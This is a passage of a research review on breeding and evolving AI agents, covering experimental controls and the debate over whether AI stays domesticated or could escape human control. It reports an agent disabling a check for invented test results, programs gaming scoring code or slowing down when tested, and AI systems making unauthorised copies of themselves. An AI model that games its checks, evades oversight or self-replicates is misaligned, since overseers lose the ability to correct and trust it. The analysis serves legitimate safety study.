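Birch is concerned about the first mistake, and argues in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that millions of users will credit AI friends and assistants with human-like consciousness because of mimicry and role-play. The commentary *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* doubts that this belief is central to the harm. A chatbot can seem to be one continuing person, and that impression could harm users who never conclude that the chatbot is conscious. In a breeding experiment, though, the belief also affects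 selection. People who think the trembling agents are suffering will spare them, so trembling will become more common in later generations.

Tomasik is more concerned about overlooking feeling where it exists, and argues that even present-day agents that learn from reward deserve a very small but nonzero degree of moral concern. On this view, sentience comes in degrees, like a symphony that does not stop because one instrument is missing. Tomasik also argues that reward learning in machines resembles that in animal brains, and that this kind of learning matters to an animal's wellbeing. The last step is the hardest to accept, because reward learning may matter to an animal only in combination with everything else its brain does.

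Tomasik's argument hardly applies to Floreano and colleagues' robots, which did not learn during their lives. It applies much better to Kanagawa and Doya's prey, many of which evolved to find the sight of a predator unrewarding. An experimenter who breeds for fear in this way is therefore breeding for the feature that would matter if such agents could suffer. A small concern about each agent could then become significant in a large population. If each agent mattered a millionth as much as a mouse, 40 million of them would matter as much as 40 mice. But nobody knows whether the right figure is a millionth or zero, and the size of the population does not help to determine it.

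Birch's manifesto also takes the second mistake seriously, since AI might achieve a form of consciousness very unlike ours. It warns that guarding against one mistake can encourage the other. Telling users that conscious AI is impossible discourages people from looking for it, while taking the possibility seriously may lead more users to see consciousness in their chatbots. The visitor to the arena has the same difficulty. If the visitor learned to ignore trembling, sympathy would no longer spread it, but the visitor would also ignore any agent that trembled from fear.

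## Testing whether the capacity itself evolved

Besides watching the agents, an experimenter can rerun their evolution, move them to a new world and alter their networks. Each check rules out a different false explanation for a high score.

### Neutral runs and repeated runs

A neutral control, with parents picked at random, tests whether mutation alone could have produced the change. Pilgrim and colleagues used this control in their two arithmetic markets and, based on the results, attributed only three of the four changes to selection.

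Repeating the whole experiment helps rule out chance as the explanation for a result. The agents in one population are relatives, so 200 agents from ten runs are closer to ten observations than to 200. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore used one value per run. They also corrected for making 12 comparisons. Without that correction, the neutral control's rise in accuracy would have counted as significant (p = 0.039).

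A single run can also give the wrong ranking of methods. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of evolving programs on five tasks. On one task, the method that looked worst with one run was the best with forty.

### Held-out worlds

An agent may have memorised cues that happened to coincide with success. To rule this out, the experimenter changes the surface features of the test but keeps what the capacity is supposed to respond to. For example, an agent that has evolved wariness should still be wary if the predator has a new colour and comes from the other side.

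Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, ran a test like this in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. They evolved one program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat 89.1% of these opponents, but on average a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9%. Most had therefore adapted to one opponent without becoming good at the game.

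A higher average score can also hide newly failed tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 evolved agents, all built on the same language model. Evolution had changed only the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around the model. Every agent solved some tasks that its ancestor had failed and failed some that its ancestor had solved. One agent's average success on banking customer-service tasks rose from 27.4% to 32.6%, with 13 tasks gained and 10 lost.

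Some of that turnover is probably due to luck. The researchers counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in eight attempts. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of being counted as solving it, so two tests of the same agent would give different results almost half the time.

Ten of the 16 agents had a higher average than their ancestors on tasks that came from the same benchmarks but were not used in evolution. Results on different benchmarks were mixed. The number of tasks solved at least once fell slightly for seven of the eight agents evolved on customer service and rose for seven of the eight evolved on coding.

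### Altering the suspected mechanism

A network may contain neurons that respond to danger but have no effect on what the agent does. Ablation, the removal of a component, can show whether that component affects behavior. For comparison, the experimenter should also remove a random part of the same size, because almost any damage can make an agent perform worse.

Wang and colleagues did the reverse, adding single components of evolved harnesses to the original agent. For comparison, they added generic reminders, such as an instruction to check the results. The evolved components did better than the matching reminders in 15 of 16 cases, so their benefit did not come merely from extra instructions.

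Components can also depend on each other. One coding agent's ancestor averaged 69.9%. Adding one evolved component alone lowered this to 69.1%, and adding another alone lowered it to 68.0%, but the complete evolved agent averaged 72.6%. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated tests, but if the differences are real, testing each component separately would have led the researchers to dismiss both.

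Removing a part can show that it matters without showing its function. For example, the clock input in Pacella and colleagues' robots mainly affected when the robots acted. The mechanism may also differ between runs. In later experiments by Kumar and colleagues, programs from separate runs came to behave more alike, but their code remained just as varied. An ablation in one population is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism in another, even if both behave the same way.

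### The same compute without selection

Comparing evolved language-model agents with independent attempts by the same model on the same budget shows how much the model could already do. Both must start with the same information. Gideoni and colleagues ran one evolutionary system on a circle-packing problem with and without expert hints in its prompt. It reached the best result previously reported for that system in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them.

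Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared evolved harnesses with repeated attempts on 89 command-line tasks. With one attempt, the original agents solved an average of 67.6% and the evolved agents 69.7%. When the original agents made five attempts and the tests picked out a successful one, they solved 82.0%. This comparison gives repeated attempts an advantage, because users often have no such tests. But evolved agents that also had five attempts solved only 79.0%.

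On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, however, evolving the harness separately for each game did 80% better than spending the same budget on revising attempts with a fixed harness. The researchers suggest that these games leave more room for improvement and give more detailed feedback.

Evolution and independent sampling can use different amounts of compute for the same number of attempts. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that an evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt, because its prompt included earlier programs. With equal tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of method and task. It was 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem. Evolution was still improving at the end of the comparison, while independent sampling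 had nearly stopped, so more tokens might increase evolution's advantage.

The researchers also had to remove programs that exploited the scoring code. One apparent fivefold advantage came from a scheduling program that placed only 3 of its 300 transactions. Without such programs, the advantage was 2%.

### A study of fear from start to finish

Winfield recommends starting with a hypothesis and varying one thing at a time. Suppose the hypothesis is that danger selects for a persistent state that makes agents wary in several ways. One rival explanation is a reflex, which depends only on what the sensors currently register. Another is a timer, which stops the agent for a fixed number of steps after each sighting of danger and changes nothing else.

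The study needs a world in which a persistent state would help. Each agent forages for 500 steps in an arena with shelters. A predator crosses at random times and often returns within 60 steps, especially after a close pass. Rustling is usually harmless, but soon after a crossing it often means the predator is coming back. An agent's score is the food it eats before it dies or time runs out. Its network has recurrent connections but no clock and no unit labelled "fear". The weights stay fixed throughout an agent's life, so it cannot have learned its caution.

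The experimenter sets up four groups of 20 populations. In the first three groups, each population has 200 agents and runs for 1,000 generations.

- **Selected:** two-agent tournaments decide which agents become parents.
- **Neutral:** parents are random.
- **Harmless visitor:** selection works as in the first group, but the "predator" cannot hurt anyone.
- **Unbred:** the program tests 200,000 random networks, as many as a selected population tests, and keeps the 200 with the highest scores.

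The experimenter then tests ten agents drawn at random from each final population, because the top scorer is partly the luckiest.

Animal research helps in choosing a test. According to *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons*, threat changes how animals respond to other sights, sounds and painful stimuli. In fish, for example, a startling sound strengthens the response to an approaching shape. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* reports that fruit flies walking slowly when a threat appears are more likely to freeze than to flee. A study that measured only freezing could therefore miss fear in flies that flee. Rustling is a useful test because a wary agent should run for shelter, whereas an agent relying on a timer would stay still.

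The main intervention is a transplant. Ten steps after the predator has gone, the experimenter copies the activity of every internal neuron from an alarmed agent into a calm agent with the same genotype. The two agents have the same position and sensor readings, so any difference in what they do next must come from their internal activity. As a control, other calm agents receive activity from a genetically identical agent that has just seen a harmless object of the same size pass.

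| Test | Reflex | Timer | Persistent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass compared with a distant one | Caution ends with the sighting in both cases | Equally long pauses | Longer caution after the close pass |
| Rustling 10 steps after the predator leaves | Same response as a calm agent | Stays still | Runs for shelter |
| Calm agent receives alarmed activity, then hears rustling | No change | Stops and stays still | Runs for shelter |
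| Alarmed agent receives calm activity, then hears rustling | No change | Resumes foraging, ignores rustling | Resumes foraging, ignores rustling |

The third row distinguishes all three explanations. A more elaborate timer might change several responses and run longer after a close pass, but it would then meet most of the definition of an emotion-like response, so it would hardly be a rival explanation.

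The experimenter must set the criterion for success in advance. One reasonable criterion is that transplanting alarmed activity makes agents run from rustling at least 30 percentage points more often than the control transplant does, and that caution lasts longer after close passes. Suppose 14 of the 20 selected populations meet this criterion, but only 2 of the 20 neutral ones do. If selection made no difference, a gap this large would occur about once in 4,000 such experiments.

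If the harmless-visitor populations passed just as often, danger would not be what favoured the state. If the unbred populations passed just as often, the state would be easy to find without breeding. The last step is to repeat the tests once with a silent predator in a colour the experimenter has not used before.

Because the recurrent connections already allow memory, a positive result could show that danger leads agents to use this memory to be wary, but not how memory itself evolves.

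### When a check decides which agents survive

These tests are informative only if they do not affect which agents reproduce. If the experimenter starts breeding from the agents that pass the transplant test, selection could favour agents that run whenever their internal activity changes abruptly, whether or not they are wary. Transplants cause such changes, which are rare in ordinary life. Ofria's organisms similarly evolved to stop replicating in the test environment. Once a test becomes part of the selection criterion, the experimenter needs a new test to find out what evolved.

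The experimenter can cause the same problem without breeding from the test results, by changing the world after each failure and starting again until a population passes. If a population without the capacity passes 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts passes is

1 − 0.95^k

If a set-up that never produces the capacity has a 5% chance of passing each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once is 5% for one attempt, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. Suppose a set-up that does produce the capacity passes 90% of the time. It is then 18 times as likely as the first set-up to pass a single attempt, but only about 1.6 times as likely to pass at least once in 20. A report that leaves out the failures therefore makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

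To keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5%, each of the 20 attempts would need a test that an agent without the capacity passes only 0.26% of the time. Even this is not enough if the experimenter reuses the same test, because they can learn from each failure how to get an agent to pass it. The final test should therefore be new. Reporting all 20 results also helps, since 18 passes out of 20 would support a very different conclusion from one.

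Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, measured this effect in systems that improve a model's written instructions. If none of *k* new versions is truly better than the original, the best one will still appear to improve the score by roughly

(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k)

Here *n* is the number of test tasks and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new and old scores. One system made 20 attempts to improve a model's instructions for mathematics and used 50 problems to choose between them. With σ = 0.24, the formula gives an apparent gain of 8.3 percentage points. A simulation of 20 worthless changes, without the formula's approximations, gave a median gain of 6.2 points. The system's measured gain was 6.0 points on the 50 problems and 0.4 on new ones.

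A second system also gained 6.0 points, on a broader score, but it had compared only three versions on 100 problems. In simulations where the changes were worthless, the median gain was 1.9 points, and the system kept a gain of 4.4 points on new problems. The same apparent gain can therefore reflect much more or less real improvement, depending on how many attempts preceded it.

### Tests that change during evolution

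Changing the test every generation makes any one shortcut less useful. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, evolved formulas to fit data and scored them on a random 10% of the training cases in each generation. This usually narrowed the gap between performance on training data and new data, with a tenth of the scoring work. But on a problem with only five input variables, the formulas did better when they were scored on every case. Random sampling also cannot remove a shortcut that works in all the cases.

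Another approach is to let the tests evolve too. In further experiments, Kumar and colleagues made each new Core War program compete against earlier winners. Over successive rounds, the programs beat or tied with a growing share of opponents they had never faced. Coevolution can also cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Competing against up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest one reduced the number of these cycles by 77%.

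*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) evolved programs and tests together, using a language model to write both. In a single attempt, the model solved 26.1% of 37 hard programming problems. Using fixed tests to choose from a population of programs that had not been evolved raised this to 33.3%. Evolving the programs against fixed tests raised it to 44.1%, but also required more calls to the model. Evolving the tests as well raised it to 49.6%. This last gain was about two problems, less than the variation between runs, so the evidence that evolving the tests helps is weak.

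Coevolution also adds the risk that a wrong test will favour programs that make the same mistake, and those programs then make the test look reliable. Silva and Perera limit this risk by keeping a few correct examples from the problem statement fixed. In the arena, the experimenter could similarly keep a few predator trials fixed, though selection might then favour agents that handle those trials in particular.

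*Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) describes language-model agents that repaired programs for checking computer networks. Once a program passed all the existing tests, a second agent read its code and wrote new tests. In every run, the program failed some of them. The process stops when the second agent finds no more failures, though some may remain.

### Keeping objectives separate

Combining several measures into one score can eliminate agents that excel on only one. Lexicase selection avoids this by applying the measures one at a time in random order. It keeps only the agents that do best on the first measure, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one parent is left.

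If the five agents from the earlier example are compared on safe time steps and hiding time, D wins whenever safe time comes first and C wins whenever hiding time comes first. Each therefore has a 50% chance of parenting any given offspring, so C's lasting wariness would probably survive.

Pareto selection keeps every agent that no other agent matches or beats on all measures. It therefore keeps B as well as C and D, because B hides longer than D and is safe for longer than C. *GEPA* (2025), which presents the second system in Giummarra and colleagues' comparison, uses a narrower version. It breeds only from prompts with the highest score on at least one training task, because the search tends to get stuck if it always copies the best prompt overall. In the arena, this rule would drop B because B doesn't have the highest score on any measure.

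Agents can lose abilities even when selection keeps tasks separate. GEPA produced four of the 16 agents in *Beneath the Surface*, and each of those four failed two to nine tasks that its ancestor had solved. Lexicase selection can also perform poorly when improving on one measure means getting worse on another. *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives* (2024) cites a problem with many such conflicts on which a Pareto method outperformed lexicase selection. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) found that larger populations preserved more specialists, up to the largest size tested, 5,000.

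Lexicase selection may not be worth the extra computing time. In Geiger and colleagues' experiments, ordinary tournament selection on random samples of cases performed about as well as a version of lexicase selection and was much faster. Neither method makes a poor measure valid. Agent C may hide for eight steps because of a timer, and lexicase selection would preserve that timer just as well as it would preserve wariness.

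### Weaker selection and early stopping

Weaker selection gives an agent with a modest score more chance to leave useful descendants. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues produced offspring from every agent in four groups of four to see which parent led to the largest improvement. On customer-service tasks, existing rules for choosing parents by score picked that parent 17.5% of the time in one group and 8.8% in the other, compared with 25% for random choice. On coding tasks, the same rules picked it more than half the time. With only four groups, this is weak evidence that random choice is better for any kind of task, but it shows that the highest-scoring agent is not always the best parent.

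The researchers also tried a stricter rule for admitting new agents, which required a higher average and allowed only limited losses on individual tasks. The best candidate survived in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 15 under the original rules. But the original rules often kept more candidates, which makes the best one more likely to be included but harder to identify afterwards.

Early stopping means ending evolution when a separate test of the capacity gets worse, even if the score is still rising. The experimenter has to test often, because the trick worth 100 points in the earlier example took over the population in five generations, and a test every ten would come too late. But frequent tests bring back the problem of repeated attempts. An experimenter who checks 20 generations and keeps the best has chosen the highest of 20 noisy results, and needs an unused test to measure how good that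 generation really is.

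## Whether breeders keep control of what they select

Early stopping works only if the experimenter decides which agents are copied and can end the run. The experimenter clearly has this control in the arena, where the agents are small networks that can't act outside the program. Experimenters may have less control over language-model agents that write code and use the internet. Researchers disagree about whether people will continue to control the selection criterion and the copying as such agents become more capable.

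In an April 2026 *PNAS* paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two kinds of scenario (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*). In a "breeder" scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment. Tryon's rats and the Darwin Gödel Machine are breeder scenarios. Avida is closer to an ecosystem, though one confined to a computer.

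### Natural selection or domestication

The dispute goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and among armed forces will favour selfish agents, whatever individual developers want. Suppose one company forbids its agent to break the law, and another only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. If some developers build altruistic agents, those agents will lose out to less altruistic ones.

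The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by selection. But so does dog breeding, they note, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Selfishness tends to evolve when selection is blind, but a breeder can select for its opposite. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated, since GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. They caution that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, because people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they "go feral", or reproduce without human supervision.

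Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) report in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that 76% to 83% of all dogs live outside direct human control. They also warn that a useful trait in a domestic species is not evidence that people selected it on purpose. Large grains, for example, seem to have evolved through competition between seedlings in cultivated ground. Some of dogs' docility may likewise have come from living around people, with little control by breeders.

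### Breeding for ability

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring, because farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which do not help an animal escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control cows largely because they are cleverer than cows. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their warning that this selection is "closing the very gap that enables human control".

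This is a claim about a correlated response, the kind of change that ruined accuracy in the token market. If ability and controllability have a negative inherited covariance, selecting for ability alone makes agents harder to control. Boudry and Friederich answer, in effect, that developers also select for controllability directly. Both claims can be true. Suppose controllability has an inherited variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with ability. By the breeder's equation, controllability still rises if its selection gradient is more than half the gradient for ability.

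The *PNAS* paper also argues that imperfect control selects for escape. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* compares this to antibiotic resistance, in which the bacteria that survive a drug are those that can evade it. Ofria's organisms evaded control in a similar way, by slowing down during the test. But they copied themselves, so they are better evidence about ecosystems than about breeding.

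In a closer example, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent disabled the check for invented test results, and the researchers' criterion gave it a perfect score. The researchers still controlled all the copying, but they had lost control of which traits it favoured. This was a failure of breeding, though it did not make the agents any harder to stop.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry's July 2026 commentary in *PNAS*, condensed from the *Brooms* essay, argues that current AI is domesticated, not feral. The essay applies this even to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see as a step towards an ecosystem, because people choose the benchmarks that determine which of its agents have offspring. Boudry also points out that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control.

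Boudry also doesn't accept that deception by current language models is evidence of evolution. Models trained on human writing will produce deceptive text in situations where a person might deceive. For deception to have evolved, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, but developers retrain models that deceive. The bidding agents described earlier don't meet this standard either.

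Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people can evaluate complex systems only by their behaviour (their "phenotype"). Tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously on one task in 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Users who then give the agent a million tasks a day will see about ten such failures in that time.

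Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is a risk but replies that until recently all breeders selected animals such as dogs for their looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics. This history is not entirely reassuring, since Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous during breeding. Farmers can stop planting a poisonous potato, so the comparison holds only while people can also stop an agent from being run.

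The reply therefore emphasises experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They challenge Boudry's position, which depends on people controlling reproduction. The experiments don't yet show evolution, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, and exact copies don't vary. But variation doesn't require copying errors. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a commentary on the *PNAS* paper, reports the paper's suggestion that a language model could identify the functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them.

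### How closely ability and control are linked

Chess programs are weak evidence on this point because their skills would not help them escape, whereas skill at programming and hacking would. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, but also as more capable of working around restrictions because of its skill in software engineering and cybersecurity. The model's documentation, excerpted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, adds that the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company had released.

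Controllability therefore has at least two parts: an agent's tendency to get round restrictions and its skill at doing so. Anthropic seems to have reduced the tendency while the skill increased. This supports Boudry's view that breeders can select for docility, and the view of Müller and colleagues that docility is not enough. Docility has not improved steadily, however, as Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of alignment, though better than most earlier Claude models. These are also Anthropic's assessments of its own models, and they rely heavily on tests of behaviour.

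Other studies have found no consistent link between ability and the tendency to misbehave:

- *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared 11 models in three reinforcement-learning environments. Larger models engaged in less harmful exploitation in one environment (a correlation of −0.84 with size) and more in the other two (0.81 and 0.72).
- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets. In two model families, greater size had opposite effects on safety.
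- *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models were less inclined to accept changes to their future values. The researchers note that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.
- Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next instead of following a consistent pattern. This share grew as models reasoned for longer, and in several settings it was higher for larger models.

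The last finding is some evidence that capable agents do not steadily pursue their own goals. It does not make them easier to control, because a limited test of behaviour can miss erratic failures.

None of these studies bred agents for ability and measured the effect on control. An experimenter could breed 20 populations from the same ancestor for programming skill alone, alongside 20 neutral comparison populations, and regularly test both groups on held-out tasks where the agent must accept a restriction or a shutdown. If control declined only in the selected populations, that would support Müller and colleagues' position. If it stayed level, or if a modest amount of direct selection for control preserved it with little loss of ability, that would support Boudry's.

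*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a preregistered replication that measured how the number of training examples needed to reach an alignment target changes with model size. If that number outgrew what developers could supply, across many kinds of misbehaviour, developers would become less able to select for docility. But the researchers caution that their case study covers one proxy, one model family and one training recipe, and is not evidence about other risks.

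### Whether a market is a breeder

Even if a careful laboratory can breed docile agents, companies and customers may select for something else. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. But they see no reason why this difficulty should favour selfishness.

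Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that this assumes centralised control. In the passages Boudry quotes, they say that selection by many parties looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Its developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to evade filters.

Boudry argues that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the many breeds of dog, and a similar variety of demands should make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. An agent bred to be addictive may do harm, as cigarettes do, but the harm comes from the aims of the people who bred it.

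The point about blame is fair, but it doesn't settle what will evolve. Breeders who disagree about everything else may all prefer an agent that finishes the job with less supervision. Selection for that trait would then add up across breeders, while their other preferences partly cancel out. The comparison with airlines also depends on customers noticing failures. Passengers hear about a crash, but a customer whose agent quietly ignores a restriction may see only that the work got done.

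Family trees of public models could help settle this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the platform Hugging Face and traced how traits pass from a model to its derivatives. One IBM model had 146 derivatives. Researchers could test a sample of these models for how reliably they accept restrictions, then calculate the covariance between that trait and the number of derivatives, which is the first term of the Price equation. A clearly negative covariance would mean the market is selecting against control, even though a person made every choice, while a positive one would look like domestication. Either result would apply only to public models, since companies keep the family trees of their other models private.

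### Who has to prove what

Müller and colleagues argue against waiting for such evidence. They cite the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

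Boudry objects that the precautionary principle covers the harms of a technology but not the harms of doing without it. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. Boudry accepts that a narrower principle might apply to irreversible catastrophes, but doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies anyone to predict what an AI system would want. The Rio wording also supports less than Müller and colleagues use it to support, because it covers only cost-effective measures.

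The burden of proof matters more for some measures than for others. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the *PNAS* authors also want AI reproduction to stay under absolute and complete centralised human control. Taken literally, that would rule out openly published model weights, which many people and companies rely on. It therefore needs better evidence than a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which few people want to do.

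The most useful evidence would show whether people could reverse an escape. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect eradication attempts to select for more resistant agents. The evidence from animals is mixed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic species go feral, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet some establish themselves there anyway. Researchers could test reversibility in a sealed network by releasing agents that copy themselves with variation and having defenders try to remove them. If defenders reliably cleared the network, even as the agents became more capable, it would be more reasonable to wait for warning signs. If they often failed, people might learn from the first real escape too late to reverse it.

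### Thresholds for evolvability

A second response in *PNAS* that July tried to make the warning usable by regulators. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that asks whether a system could become a lineage. It covers five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
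- whether something changes them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- whether rewards, benchmarks, sales or survival select among the versions
- whether the system can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing

Developers of high-impact agents would record the descent of prompts, memories, tools and models. They could not release agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and they would have to run shutdown tests specified in advance.

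The arithmetic market clearly has heredity, variation and selection and was harmless, so those three properties don't make a system dangerous by themselves. Self-copying and outside access could turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but most of those they list are prohibitions or procedures without numbers.

One possible measure of control is the average number of further copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections. Suppose defenders remove 90% of copies before they can reproduce, and each of the rest makes three more. The average is then 0.3, and the lineage soon dies out. But if a variant evades half of the removals, 55% of its copies reproduce. Its average is then 1.65, and one such agent has about 150 descendants in the tenth generation.

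By this measure, control need not be perfect, as long as the average stays below one for every variant that arises. To establish that, testers would have to breed the most evasive variants they could inside a sealed network and apply the threshold to those as well as to the agent that the developer plans to release.
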